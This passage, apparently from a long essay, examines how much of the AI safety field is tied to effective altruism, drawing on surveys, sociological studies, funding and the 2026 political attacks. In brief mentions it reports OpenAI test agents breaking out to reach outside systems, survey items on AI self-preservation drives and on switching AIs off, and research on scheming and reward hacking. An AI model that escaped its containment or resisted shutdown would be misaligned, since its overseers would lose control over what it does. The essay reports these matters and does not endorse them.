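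MacAskill's first reason was timing. A typical member is about 20 and needs roughly three years before doing useful safety work, so a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. That is too late to help if advanced AI arrives very soon. If it arrives later, he expects other problems to have become relatively more important, such as the treatment of conscious AI systems or the use of AI to seize political power, and a broad EA group could prepare students for those. His second reason was that students have unusual freedom to explore strange new ideas, which a group devoted to one established field might not encourage.

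The best counterargument MacAskill had heard was that interest in AI safety is booming, and a group with "AI safety" in its name can attract students who would never go to an EA meeting. He thought this was a strong point and decided that the right choice depends on the university. Where possible, he would have both kinds of group, with some joint events.

MacAskill himself acknowledged that the other problems have almost no pipeline of their own and can't yet absorb many people. A student who becomes interested in AI safety can apply to a dozen fellowships, while one who becomes interested in the political rights of AI systems may find nothing to apply to. A small campus may also be unable to sustain two groups. The guide to talent pipelines reports that many EA and AI safety groups already struggle to stay active and find new leaders.

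The commenter cb gave another reason students might prefer the newer groups. At cb's university, the AI safety group had been "more exciting and serious and intellectually alive" than the EA group. Its members spent more of their own time on the ideas and changed their career plans. But people with EA values had led it, at least at first. In cases like this, effective altruists still have a good deal of influence over what students learn, even though the EA group has lost members.

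### Founders, funders and participants

Olvera writes that AI safety built its own pipelines as it grew, and she gives BlueDot as an example. But much of the training system began within effective altruism, judging by its founders. BlueDot came out of an EA group before becoming independent, and MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours. Kidd was an organiser of the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, before he ran MATS.

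The funding has changed even less. Coefficient Giving has supported 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) wrote that, after two years as a grantmaker there, he was surprised by the return on such programmes. He knew of at least four organisations whose fellowship applications had surged within about a year. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding them, many of these programmes would have to find another donor or shrink.

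The participants' professional backgrounds are much more varied. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a former Google software engineer and a physicist who spent ten years as an investigative journalist. ERA's summer group includes a machine-learning engineer who took a BlueDot course and an Oxford undergraduate who is working with staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The biographies don't show how many fellows have EA ties.

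Some routes into the field, such as doctorates, direct hiring by companies and civil service competitions, do not depend on effective altruism at any stage. Lena, the robotics researcher, would not appear in any of the data on fellowships. These routes probably account for a growing share of newcomers as companies and governments hire more people. Effective altruism may therefore already supply only a minority of recruits, even though its donors still pay for most of the programmes created specifically to train people for AI safety.

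## What surveys say about beliefs and affiliation

Nobody appears to have published a representative estimate of the share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists. That would require a random sample of the whole field and a direct question about affiliation, and no survey so far seems to have had both. Some surveys reached people in AI safety through EA organisations or forums, and others asked effective altruists how highly they rate AI as a cause. These surveys measure what each group believes reasonably well but are a poor guide to how much the groups overlap.

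### Invitation-only surveys of the field

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it, and asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, on one measure they gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to contact with particular people, 15% to writings and 10% to groups and discussion forums. The most influential items included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), EA groups, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer.

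The survey is not good evidence that people enter the field through EA networks, because the invitations went out through much the same networks. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers mostly invited people they knew, so it expected to have missed many others. Rose adds that the answers are mainly success stories, because people whom the movement had driven away would not have been invited.

In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of CEA asked more directly about effective altruism. They wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood, and 19 replied. Asked whether, among equally talented people, engaging with EA makes safety work better or worse, most of those who answered said better, for example because EA teaches people to take risks seriously and set priorities sensibly. But a majority also agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute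 to AI safety should drop the brand. Respondents were evenly split on whether non-EAs doing important safety work view the movement favourably. Justen and colleagues warn that CEA is less likely to know experts who think EA makes safety work worse.

The latest survey of this kind, from February 2026, covers people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small event that CEA runs for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Of the 59, 43 wanted more spending on efforts to stop people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly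 against more spending on the risk of misaligned AI, which first brought many people into the field.

The published results include no figure for affiliation. One commenter on the EA Forum objected that CEA had selected guests who already shared its outlook, and guessed that these guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected but thought attendees had formed their own views. The 59 respondents clearly can't represent university labs or government institutes.

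### AE Studio's paired surveys

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, separately surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism but not in technical alignment, and about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and donated $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in AE Studio's sample of alignment researchers and by about two to one in its sample of effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive, compared with 55% of the researchers. AE Studio set out to recruit two separate groups and doesn't report how many of the researchers also considered themselves effective altruists, so these differences may not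 mean that the communities had separated.

The results for effective altruists caused the most argument. They rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They had expected the community to average 4.43 for AI risk, but the average was 3.84. Only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. AE Studio described their views on longtermism as lukewarm.

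A researcher from Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the much larger EA Survey, disputed this. In its data, people who worked for EA organisations or directly on a cause gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. He thought "promising" was a poor choice of word because a respondent can call every cause promising, and because the word may suggest something new and undeveloped. He saw the community as divided between supporters and opponents of longtermism rather than lukewarm about it.

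I think the critic is mostly right, partly because of who was sampled. A survey of effective altruists that leaves out those working on technical alignment misses many of the people who would rate AI highest. Animal charities received 81 of the 164 donations that AE Studio made on behalf of the effective altruists, or about half, while respondents to that year's EA Survey wanted to give animals about a quarter of the movement's resources. Choosing a charity for $40 is not the same as dividing up a movement's budget, but animal advocates were probably over-represented.

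Other readers doubted the alignment sample. One had filled in the survey after AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme short of money, shared it with participants. This reader wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. About 40% of the researchers' donations went to the camp. The camp's sharing of the survey may have affected the results, because about 75% of those who had never published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 55% of those who had. AE Studio replied that only seven people had mentioned involvement with the camp, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that roughly three-quarters had done it for more than a year. The sample seems to have consisted mostly of real researchers, but they were readers of two websites.

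### AI priorities in the EA Survey

The EA Survey has much larger samples, though they are no more random. Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with the community, "however loosely". The 2024 survey, which appears to be the latest with published results on causes, had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022.

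About 1,850 survey respondents rated how much of the effective altruism movement's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". They rated AI risks level with global health and poverty. About 70% gave each of these causes one of the two highest ratings, and 35% called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Support for work on AI has risen steadily since the first survey in 2015, when global poverty was far ahead.

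Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources by percentage. Highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% to longtermist causes, and less engaged respondents allocated 29.7%. In a 2023 survey of leaders invited to a meeting about the movement's future, which 41 of 45 answered, the average allocation was 65% for existential risks, including 47% for AI alone. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people closer to the centre of effective altruism seem to favour work on AI more. An outsider who meets only the leaders will think the movement is mostly about AI, although many ordinary members give to malaria charities.

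Concern about AI is only partly a result of longtermism. Respondents split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". Average agreement with that statement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the priority respondents gave to AI rose. Those who agreed still tended to rate AI higher.

In a supplementary 2023 survey, most respondents said effective altruism's principles had mattered more to them than its specific causes. When asked if they would have joined a movement that did little about the causes they cared about most, 57.2% thought it at least probable, but 31.5% thought they more likely would not have (*EA Survey*). The question covered all causes, so the results don't show how many people joined because of AI. If people who care mainly about AI are like that 31.5%, they now have little reason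 to go through effective altruism to get into AI safety.

None of this shows what share of the safety field is EA, but it allows a crude guess. In 2024, 28.7% of respondents, or roughly 600 people, said their main way of doing good was to work full-time on an important cause. If I assume that a third of them worked on AI safety, that makes 200 people, equal to 18% of the number on McAleese's list (1,093). I would not put much weight on the 18%, because the survey also misses an unknown number of effective altruists and McAleese's list misses many safety workers.

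### What other AI experts know and accept

Researchers outside these networks may share their worries without using the same terms. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

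Field first asked how well people knew certain concepts, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. For scalable oversight the figure was 58%, and for instrumental convergence it was 63%. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

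He then asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of these statements.

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
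| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them answered this part, too few for their averages to be much more than illustrative.

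Half of all respondents agreed that advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves, even though most barely knew the term for the argument. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought the risk was overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. The two are compatible, because a person can find the public warnings exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem. Field also cites a much larger AI Impacts survey of conference authors, in which about 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%.

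Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's minds, though a few pages may be too little to show an effect.

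The response rate was only 10%, and people already interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, so true familiarity may be even lower. The answers are also about two years old, and fewer experts would now dismiss AGI as too far away. Still, the answers show that concern about catastrophe had spread well beyond the people who know the safety literature. None of the nine statements covered whether these experts also compare causes or give special weight to future generations, so that remains unknown.

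### Biases in self-reported affiliation

Surveys understate the share of effective altruists because some won't admit to the label. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled being uneasy about giving honest forecasts in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, for fear of making the community "seem a bit weird". The commenter gave them anyway, and believed the survey was anonymous. Admitting to a label that the US Defense Department has since used as an insult must be harder, especially for a civil servant. Questions about identity also miss people who share the movement's ideas but sincerely don't see themselves as members.

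Pressure can also lead people to overstate their support for EA. An applicant to an EA-funded fellowship may exaggerate their enthusiasm, and a guest at a CEA event has little reason to hide theirs.

Surveys that recruit through EA channels overstate the share of effective altruists in the field, because people who never read those channels can't answer. Some effective altruists may deny the label out of embarrassment, which lowers the measured share, but I expect the recruitment bias to be larger. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 600 of the 2,000 people in a field, or 30%, are effective altruists. If 30% of them answer a survey posted on the EA Forum, but only 10% of everyone else does, the survey gets 180 replies from effective altruists and 140 from others, so the apparent share is 56%. If a quarter of the 180 deny the label, the apparent share falls to 42%, which is still too high.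 Nearly half would have to deny it for the result to be correct.

A random sample would remove most of the recruitment bias but not people's reluctance to use the label, so the result would more likely be too low.

### A survey that would settle the share

A survey of the field first needs a list of people that doesn't come from EA networks. A researcher could combine staff from the organisations on McAleese's list, company safety teams and government institutes with people who publish safety papers at the main conferences, then draw a random sample from each group. A university with no stake in the answer should run the survey. The invitation should not mention effective altruism, and respondents should get cash rather than a donation to charity, because a donation appeals most to people who already care about charities.

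The survey should ask about the four EA ties separately. Respondents would say whether they consider themselves effective altruists now and whether they did five years ago, which would show how many have dropped the label. They would also list the courses, events and contacts that led to their first safety job. To find out how they reason, the survey could ask whether they would leave AI safety if convinced that another problem was more pressing. Grant records are a better source of information on funding, because employees often don't know who pays for their jobs.

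A standard technique for questions people don't like to answer is to show half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I have lived abroad", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I consider myself an effective altruist". If the second group's average is higher by 0.3, about 30% of respondents consider themselves effective altruists, and nobody has had to admit it. With 600 replies, this method would estimate the share only to within about 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a direct question, so it could detect concealment only if it were widespread.

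Getting 600 replies would be the hardest part, because at Field's response rate it would take 6,000 invitations, more than most estimates of the number of people in the field. The large employers would have to encourage their staff to take part, and AI companies and government institutes may not want the answer published.

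## How outside observers describe the field

Most of the sociologists, journalists and political opponents who have described AI safety see effective altruism in far more of the field than headcounts show, because they look at shared ideas and personal ties rather than at who founded each organisation. Some of them interviewed people or studied the field's writings, while others mainly wanted to discredit the field.

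### A community that produces its own knowledge

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic account. Shazeda Ahmed had earlier studied China's social credit system and worked on the paper with colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), according to a talk announcement from the centre. They argue that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Their qualitative study examines four things that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

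Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student whose worries, career plan and technical reading all come from one community. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums that discuss the future of AI. The student then decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other forum users posted.

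The forums give established members a lot of influence over what newcomers read. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong discusses AI risk, reports that the site's moderators check every first post by hand and that some users' votes count more than others'. The Alignment Forum is stricter. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough.

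Forecasts and prizes can reinforce this. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon gives readers a reason to change careers, and some of them later write forecasts themselves. Prizes pay people to work on a question the sponsor has chosen, but they can also bring in disagreement. Unusually for a funder, the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Bankman-Fried's FTX, offered up to $1.5 million in 2022 for arguments that would substantially change its views about AI.

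The main danger in such a community is uniform thinking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses the study as a warning that close networks built on trust and reputation can turn a field into a monoculture. Transformer gives a possible example. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research reflects the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences.

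The friendships also save time. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on forums and prize competitions that attract effective altruists and rationalists. Anyone who studies these will find a close community with shared ideas. An engineer who verifies neural networks at a technical university and never opens LessWrong would not appear. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out neighbouring communities, so they show how the founding community works but not how much of the field belongs to it.

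The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Editors with that view would probably welcome a paper on a rich community's influence, but that doesn't make the study's description wrong.

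Ahmed later went further in a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*. According to the programme's summary, she said that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of that urgency comes from American fear that China will build AGI first. The second claim is now at best partly true, because in September 2026 the Trump administration was using competition with China as an argument against AI safety.

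A second academic study found more disagreement inside the movement. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. The AI safety part draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and on 15 later interviews. They conclude that effective altruists try to reshape whole fields of expertise and argue openly among themselves about how to do it.

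The interviews show why people without EA ideas once stayed away. A computer science professor said that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and be unable to support his students. A graduate student had found the arguments hard to square with what he knew about machine learning, and changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people. (The paper's funding figures need care. It gives $211 million as Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, out of $270 million for the whole field, which is almost certainly an error. The centre's founding grant was $5.6 million.)

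### What has changed since 2024

In his July 2026 paper, Navaie of Lancaster University argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers. Most AI papers show that a system can do something, and a success rate of 99.9% is excellent. A safety paper has to show that a system won't do something even when someone tries to make it, and the 0.1% of cases where it fails could include a catastrophe.

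He checked ten alignment papers against this ideal. Nine discussed their limitations properly. Four tested the worst case, and all four were about robustness or attacking models, where testing the worst case is the purpose of the work. Only one met his marker for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result.

This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie coded all the papers himself. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers and no earlier sample of safety papers, so the pilot can't show whether the field has improved since Ahmed and colleagues described it. It also can't link the lack of checks to effective altruism. Navaie notes that independent replication is uncommon throughout mainstream AI, so a researcher with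 no exposure to EA could have learned the same habit during doctoral training.

Other evidence suggests that the founding community has less control over what counts as knowledge. Large conferences publish many times more safety papers than they did in 2020, so reviewers from outside the community now judge much more of the work. Critics also have secure jobs inside the field. One is Chris Summerfield, research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, which was only a few months old when Ahmed and colleagues published their study. In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, on which Summerfield was lead author, he and his coauthors warn that research on scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of scientists who thought they had taught apes language. They write that most papers on scheming come from overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community", and they warn of groupthink.

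Academics have become less suspicious too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that colleagues used to treat the safety community like someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls AI safety a very hot topic among students. Ideas from the forums have also reached academia. Navaie bases part of his proposal on a LessWrong series by Nora Ammann, which he discusses alongside the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn.

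### Rao's "EA formation"

Venkatesh Rao has blogged near the rationalist community for almost twenty years and has friends in it. In *EA Safety* (September 2026), he argued that the important question is who "has been formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods" and acts on them, and that it is pointless to ask who is a member of effective altruism. He calls what these ideas and methods have shaped the "EA formation", which includes philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry.

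Rao objects to the formation's style of moral reasoning, not its aims. He finds the reasoning abstract and short of evidence, and says it claims to cover everything and comes with strong pressure to act on its conclusions. He argues that people in the formation are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by being 60% confident instead of 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself. When another moral tradition or a practical skill might reveal something their calculations can't represent, he thinks they try to improve the analysis when they should accept its limits.

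Rao's account helps explain how reasoning from EA ideas, one of the four EA ties, can go undetected in membership lists. People can keep reasoning this way after they drop the label and stop receiving EA grants and conference invitations. They can also absorb a way of thinking without noticing, so Rao doesn't need to accuse anyone of hiding a connection to EA.

It is hard to tell who is outside the formation. Insurers, weather forecasters and nuclear regulators all use probabilities, and most Americans fear extinction, so neither trait shows that someone belongs to it. If every safety researcher who reasons carefully about rare disasters counts as "formed", no observation could count against the theory.

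Rao's distinction between two kinds of doubt suggests a fairer test. A researcher could describe a decision in which a calculation favours one option, but people with long practical experience object for reasons they can't put into numbers. Effective altruists, aviation engineers and AI safety workers would each say how much weight the objection deserves. Safety workers who answered like the engineers would be outside the formation, whoever paid them. If people who entered through ordinary computer science answered like effective altruists, that would be good evidence for Rao's view. Asking them again after a few years in the field would be better still, since people who already think this way may be more likely to join.

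Nobody appears to have done this, and the existing evidence points both ways. MATS mentors favoured applicants who shared the programme's views on AI risks, so the field selects for some shared beliefs. In the survey cited in *From paperclips to bombs*, 63.9% of users of LessWrong, the rationalists' own website, accepted consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. That is a high share, but it leaves out more than a third of users.

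Taillandier and colleagues' interviews pose a problem for Rao's argument, because several of the effective altruists interviewed doubt the model itself. One said that big expected values are "kind of like magic numbers". Open Philanthropy also practised "worldview diversification", dividing money among causes that rest on different moral views instead of giving everything to the one that scores highest. A movement unable to doubt its own calculations would probably not have adopted this policy, though Rao could reply that a funder still decides the shares.

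Navaie is a borderline case under Rao's definition. He writes about existential catastrophe, wants researchers to quantify the risks that remain, and cites Bostrom. But his models for doing better are aircraft certification, nuclear regulation and clinical trials, all of which are older than effective altruism.

### The attacks of September 2026

Politicians used the label much more loosely. In mid-September, after AI company leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department published its "Americanism, not effective altruism" post. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reports. Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to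 force the military into submission.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, argued that organisations linked to effective altruism (EA) form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and could cause America to lose its lead. Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

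Forlini suggests that the movement is a convenient target because its makeup lets opponents easily portray it as a remote elite. In a 2024 survey, its members were about 70% left-leaning, 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. She describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

The most detailed version of the network theory appeared in a Stanford student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI down. Wang's account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's test agents had broken out and gained access to outside systems. Two days later, a Democratic and a Republican congressman each introduced a bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government, in an open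 letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Wang traces both nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, to effective altruism. Some of the links are real. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Others are very weak. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, once worked for an institute that promotes technological progress. He also gave money to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group financed mainly by Anthropic.

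These facts show that people with EA ties helped organise a letter. They don't show that anyone planned the campaign before the incident, and nothing in them suggests that the 1,300 employees who signed were effective altruists. Lawmakers and campaigners of every kind act quickly after an accident. The same method would link the newspaper to Sankar, because Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, but that link wouldn't prove that the two had coordinated their attacks.

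Hostility also came from people who want AI regulated. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) imagines governments ignoring the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead paying eccentric bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly the drones. Greenwood wants experienced safety engineers to regulate AI through the slow, dull process that governments used for drones. The satire fits the field of 2014 better than today's, since most safety papers at large conferences now study how existing models work, how they fail and how to train them. But Greenwood's advice to learn from aviation is close to Navaie's.

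### Public opinion

A Politico poll published in the same week found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Sputnik's Chinese-language service, a Russian state outlet, reports that the firm Public First conducted the poll online from 13 to 15 September, and that 17% of respondents thought destruction almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. It also reports that 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted development to continue.

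Forlini cites this poll as a sign that worry has grown since the administration began its campaign. The poll can't show that, because Public First conducted it in the first days of the campaign. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links the result to warnings from industry figures just before the poll, which is more plausible but also unproven.

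Later polls found similar levels of concern. At the end of September, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. A September survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

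The latest EA Survey had about 2,000 respondents, while 63% of American adults is more than 150 million people, so hardly any of those adults can have reached their view by comparing causes. EA-funded campaigns may still have helped spread the worry, as Sacks believes, and the polls can't rule this out because the pollsters didn't ask people where their worry came from. The polls do show that the public has its own priorities. According to Quinnipiac's commentary, Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

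The attacks may matter more for their effect on the division between parties. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If Republicans come to think of AI safety as a left-wing cause, researchers with no EA ties will also find it harder to get a hearing from them.

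### Olvera and Williams on separation

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended an EA conference in 2017, replied to the attacks in October. She argues that AI safety "is becoming a separate movement". The people she knows in it work on computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and export controls, and many would rather not be called "AI safety".

She also objects that the public judges both movements by a loud minority who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. She points out that MacAskill was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that makes their case. After many conversations, she suspects that some of them privately think the risk is lower and express certainty to make others act, which strikes much of the field as dishonest.

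Olvera's evidence comes mostly from her own acquaintances, but the survey of guests at the Summit on Existential Security partly supports her. Their median estimate of the risk was 25%, so those above 50% were a minority even at an event for people who worry about such risks. Most people would still find a one-in-four chance alarming. Olvera is right that the field doesn't share one extreme forecast, though its leaders are less moderate than her description of everyday work suggests.

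In November, Connor Williams criticized effective altruism from the opposite direction, arguing that it has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to letting AI take over the future from humanity. He wants humanists, who put human beings first, to lead instead.

There is good evidence for the first charge. People with EA ties founded and financed Anthropic, and its employees may soon be among the largest donors to safety work. But the charge is hard to reconcile with Wang's. Wang accuses effective altruists of organising a campaign to slow the AI companies down, while Williams thinks they are too tied to those companies to stop them. Both can be partly right, because some effective altruists build AI and others campaign against building it, and the label alone is not enough to predict what any one of them will do.

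The second charge is about beliefs, and nobody appears to have surveyed effective altruists on it. Williams has an ally inside AI safety in Hendrycks, whose essay *Suicidal Compassion* warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. It appeared in AI Frontiers, the magazine that also published Williams's essay. Open Philanthropy has funded Hendrycks's centre, yet he attacks a philosophy that many people associate with effective altruism, which is some evidence against the idea that the money buys agreement.

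No prominent effective altruist seems to have answered Williams directly. The obvious reply is that humanists don't need anyone to step aside. The polls suggest that many people would be receptive to their view, and elected politicians already appeal to those people. After the Politico poll, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for compulsory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Humanists would find it harder to replace the money and trained researchers, most of which still come through EA-funded institutions.

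### Whether workers without EA ties can avoid the label

Each of these observers draws the boundary differently. Lena, the robotics researcher whose only tie to effective altruism is a Coefficient grant, would be inside some boundaries and outside others.

| Observer | What puts a person inside | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Sharing the community's values and taking part in its forums, forecasts, research or prizes | Probably outside |
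| Rao | Having absorbed EA ideas and methods, and acting on them | Outside, unless her colleagues' thinking has changed hers |
| Wang | A past employer, funder, donation or forum account with EA links | Inside, because of her grant |
| Sacks | Belonging to an EA-linked organisation that pushes for regulation | Inside only if her laboratory campaigns |
| Olvera | Joining because of EA | Outside |

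Lena can't do much about Wang's test, short of giving up her grant. Most AI safety philanthropy comes from EA-linked donors, so a large part of the non-profit field is in the same position. Denying that she is an effective altruist wouldn't help much either, since critics have not accepted the Amodeis' denials, though the Amodeis do have old ties to explain.

Lena's public statements might matter more than her ties. Critics have paid little attention to people who quietly test models or write papers on reward hacking, and a lot of attention to people who call for AI to slow down. Wang, like Goertzel, made Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic part of an organised campaign. If Lena signed an open letter, somebody would probably look up her grant.

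Government staff have had more success at avoiding association with effective altruism. Few people would mistake a former GCHQ officer or a Vote Leave campaigner for an effective altruist, but most researchers don't have such backgrounds. People still associated Paul Christiano with the movement after he joined the US AI Safety Institute.

Researchers can also drop the label "AI safety" and describe their work as cybersecurity, reliability or export control, as many of Olvera's acquaintances prefer to do. This protects them, but it distorts how outsiders see the rest of the field. People with no EA ties have the least reason to keep a name that attracts political attacks. If they drop it first, those who still say they work on "AI safety" will increasingly look like effective altruists, even as the work spreads to people who are not.

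## Where the field's research ideas came from

Outside observers mostly judge AI safety by its people and funders, but any distinctive contribution from effective altruism (EA) should also be visible in the research. One way to look for it is to take ideas the field uses today and ask who proposed each one, what EA ties they had at the time, who else was working on something similar, and who carries it on now. If effective altruists proposed an idea when nobody else was working on anything similar, that would be good evidence that they added something.

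Four widely used ideas are connected to EA to varying degrees: training models from human feedback, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and company policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Adversarial robustness is a useful comparison because it developed mainly outside the movement.

### Training models from human feedback

Nobody can easily write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and a badly written one leads to reward hacking. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the behaviour instead. Their method repeats three steps:

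1. The system tries things out, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns to score clips the way people would, and the system trains to earn high scores from it.

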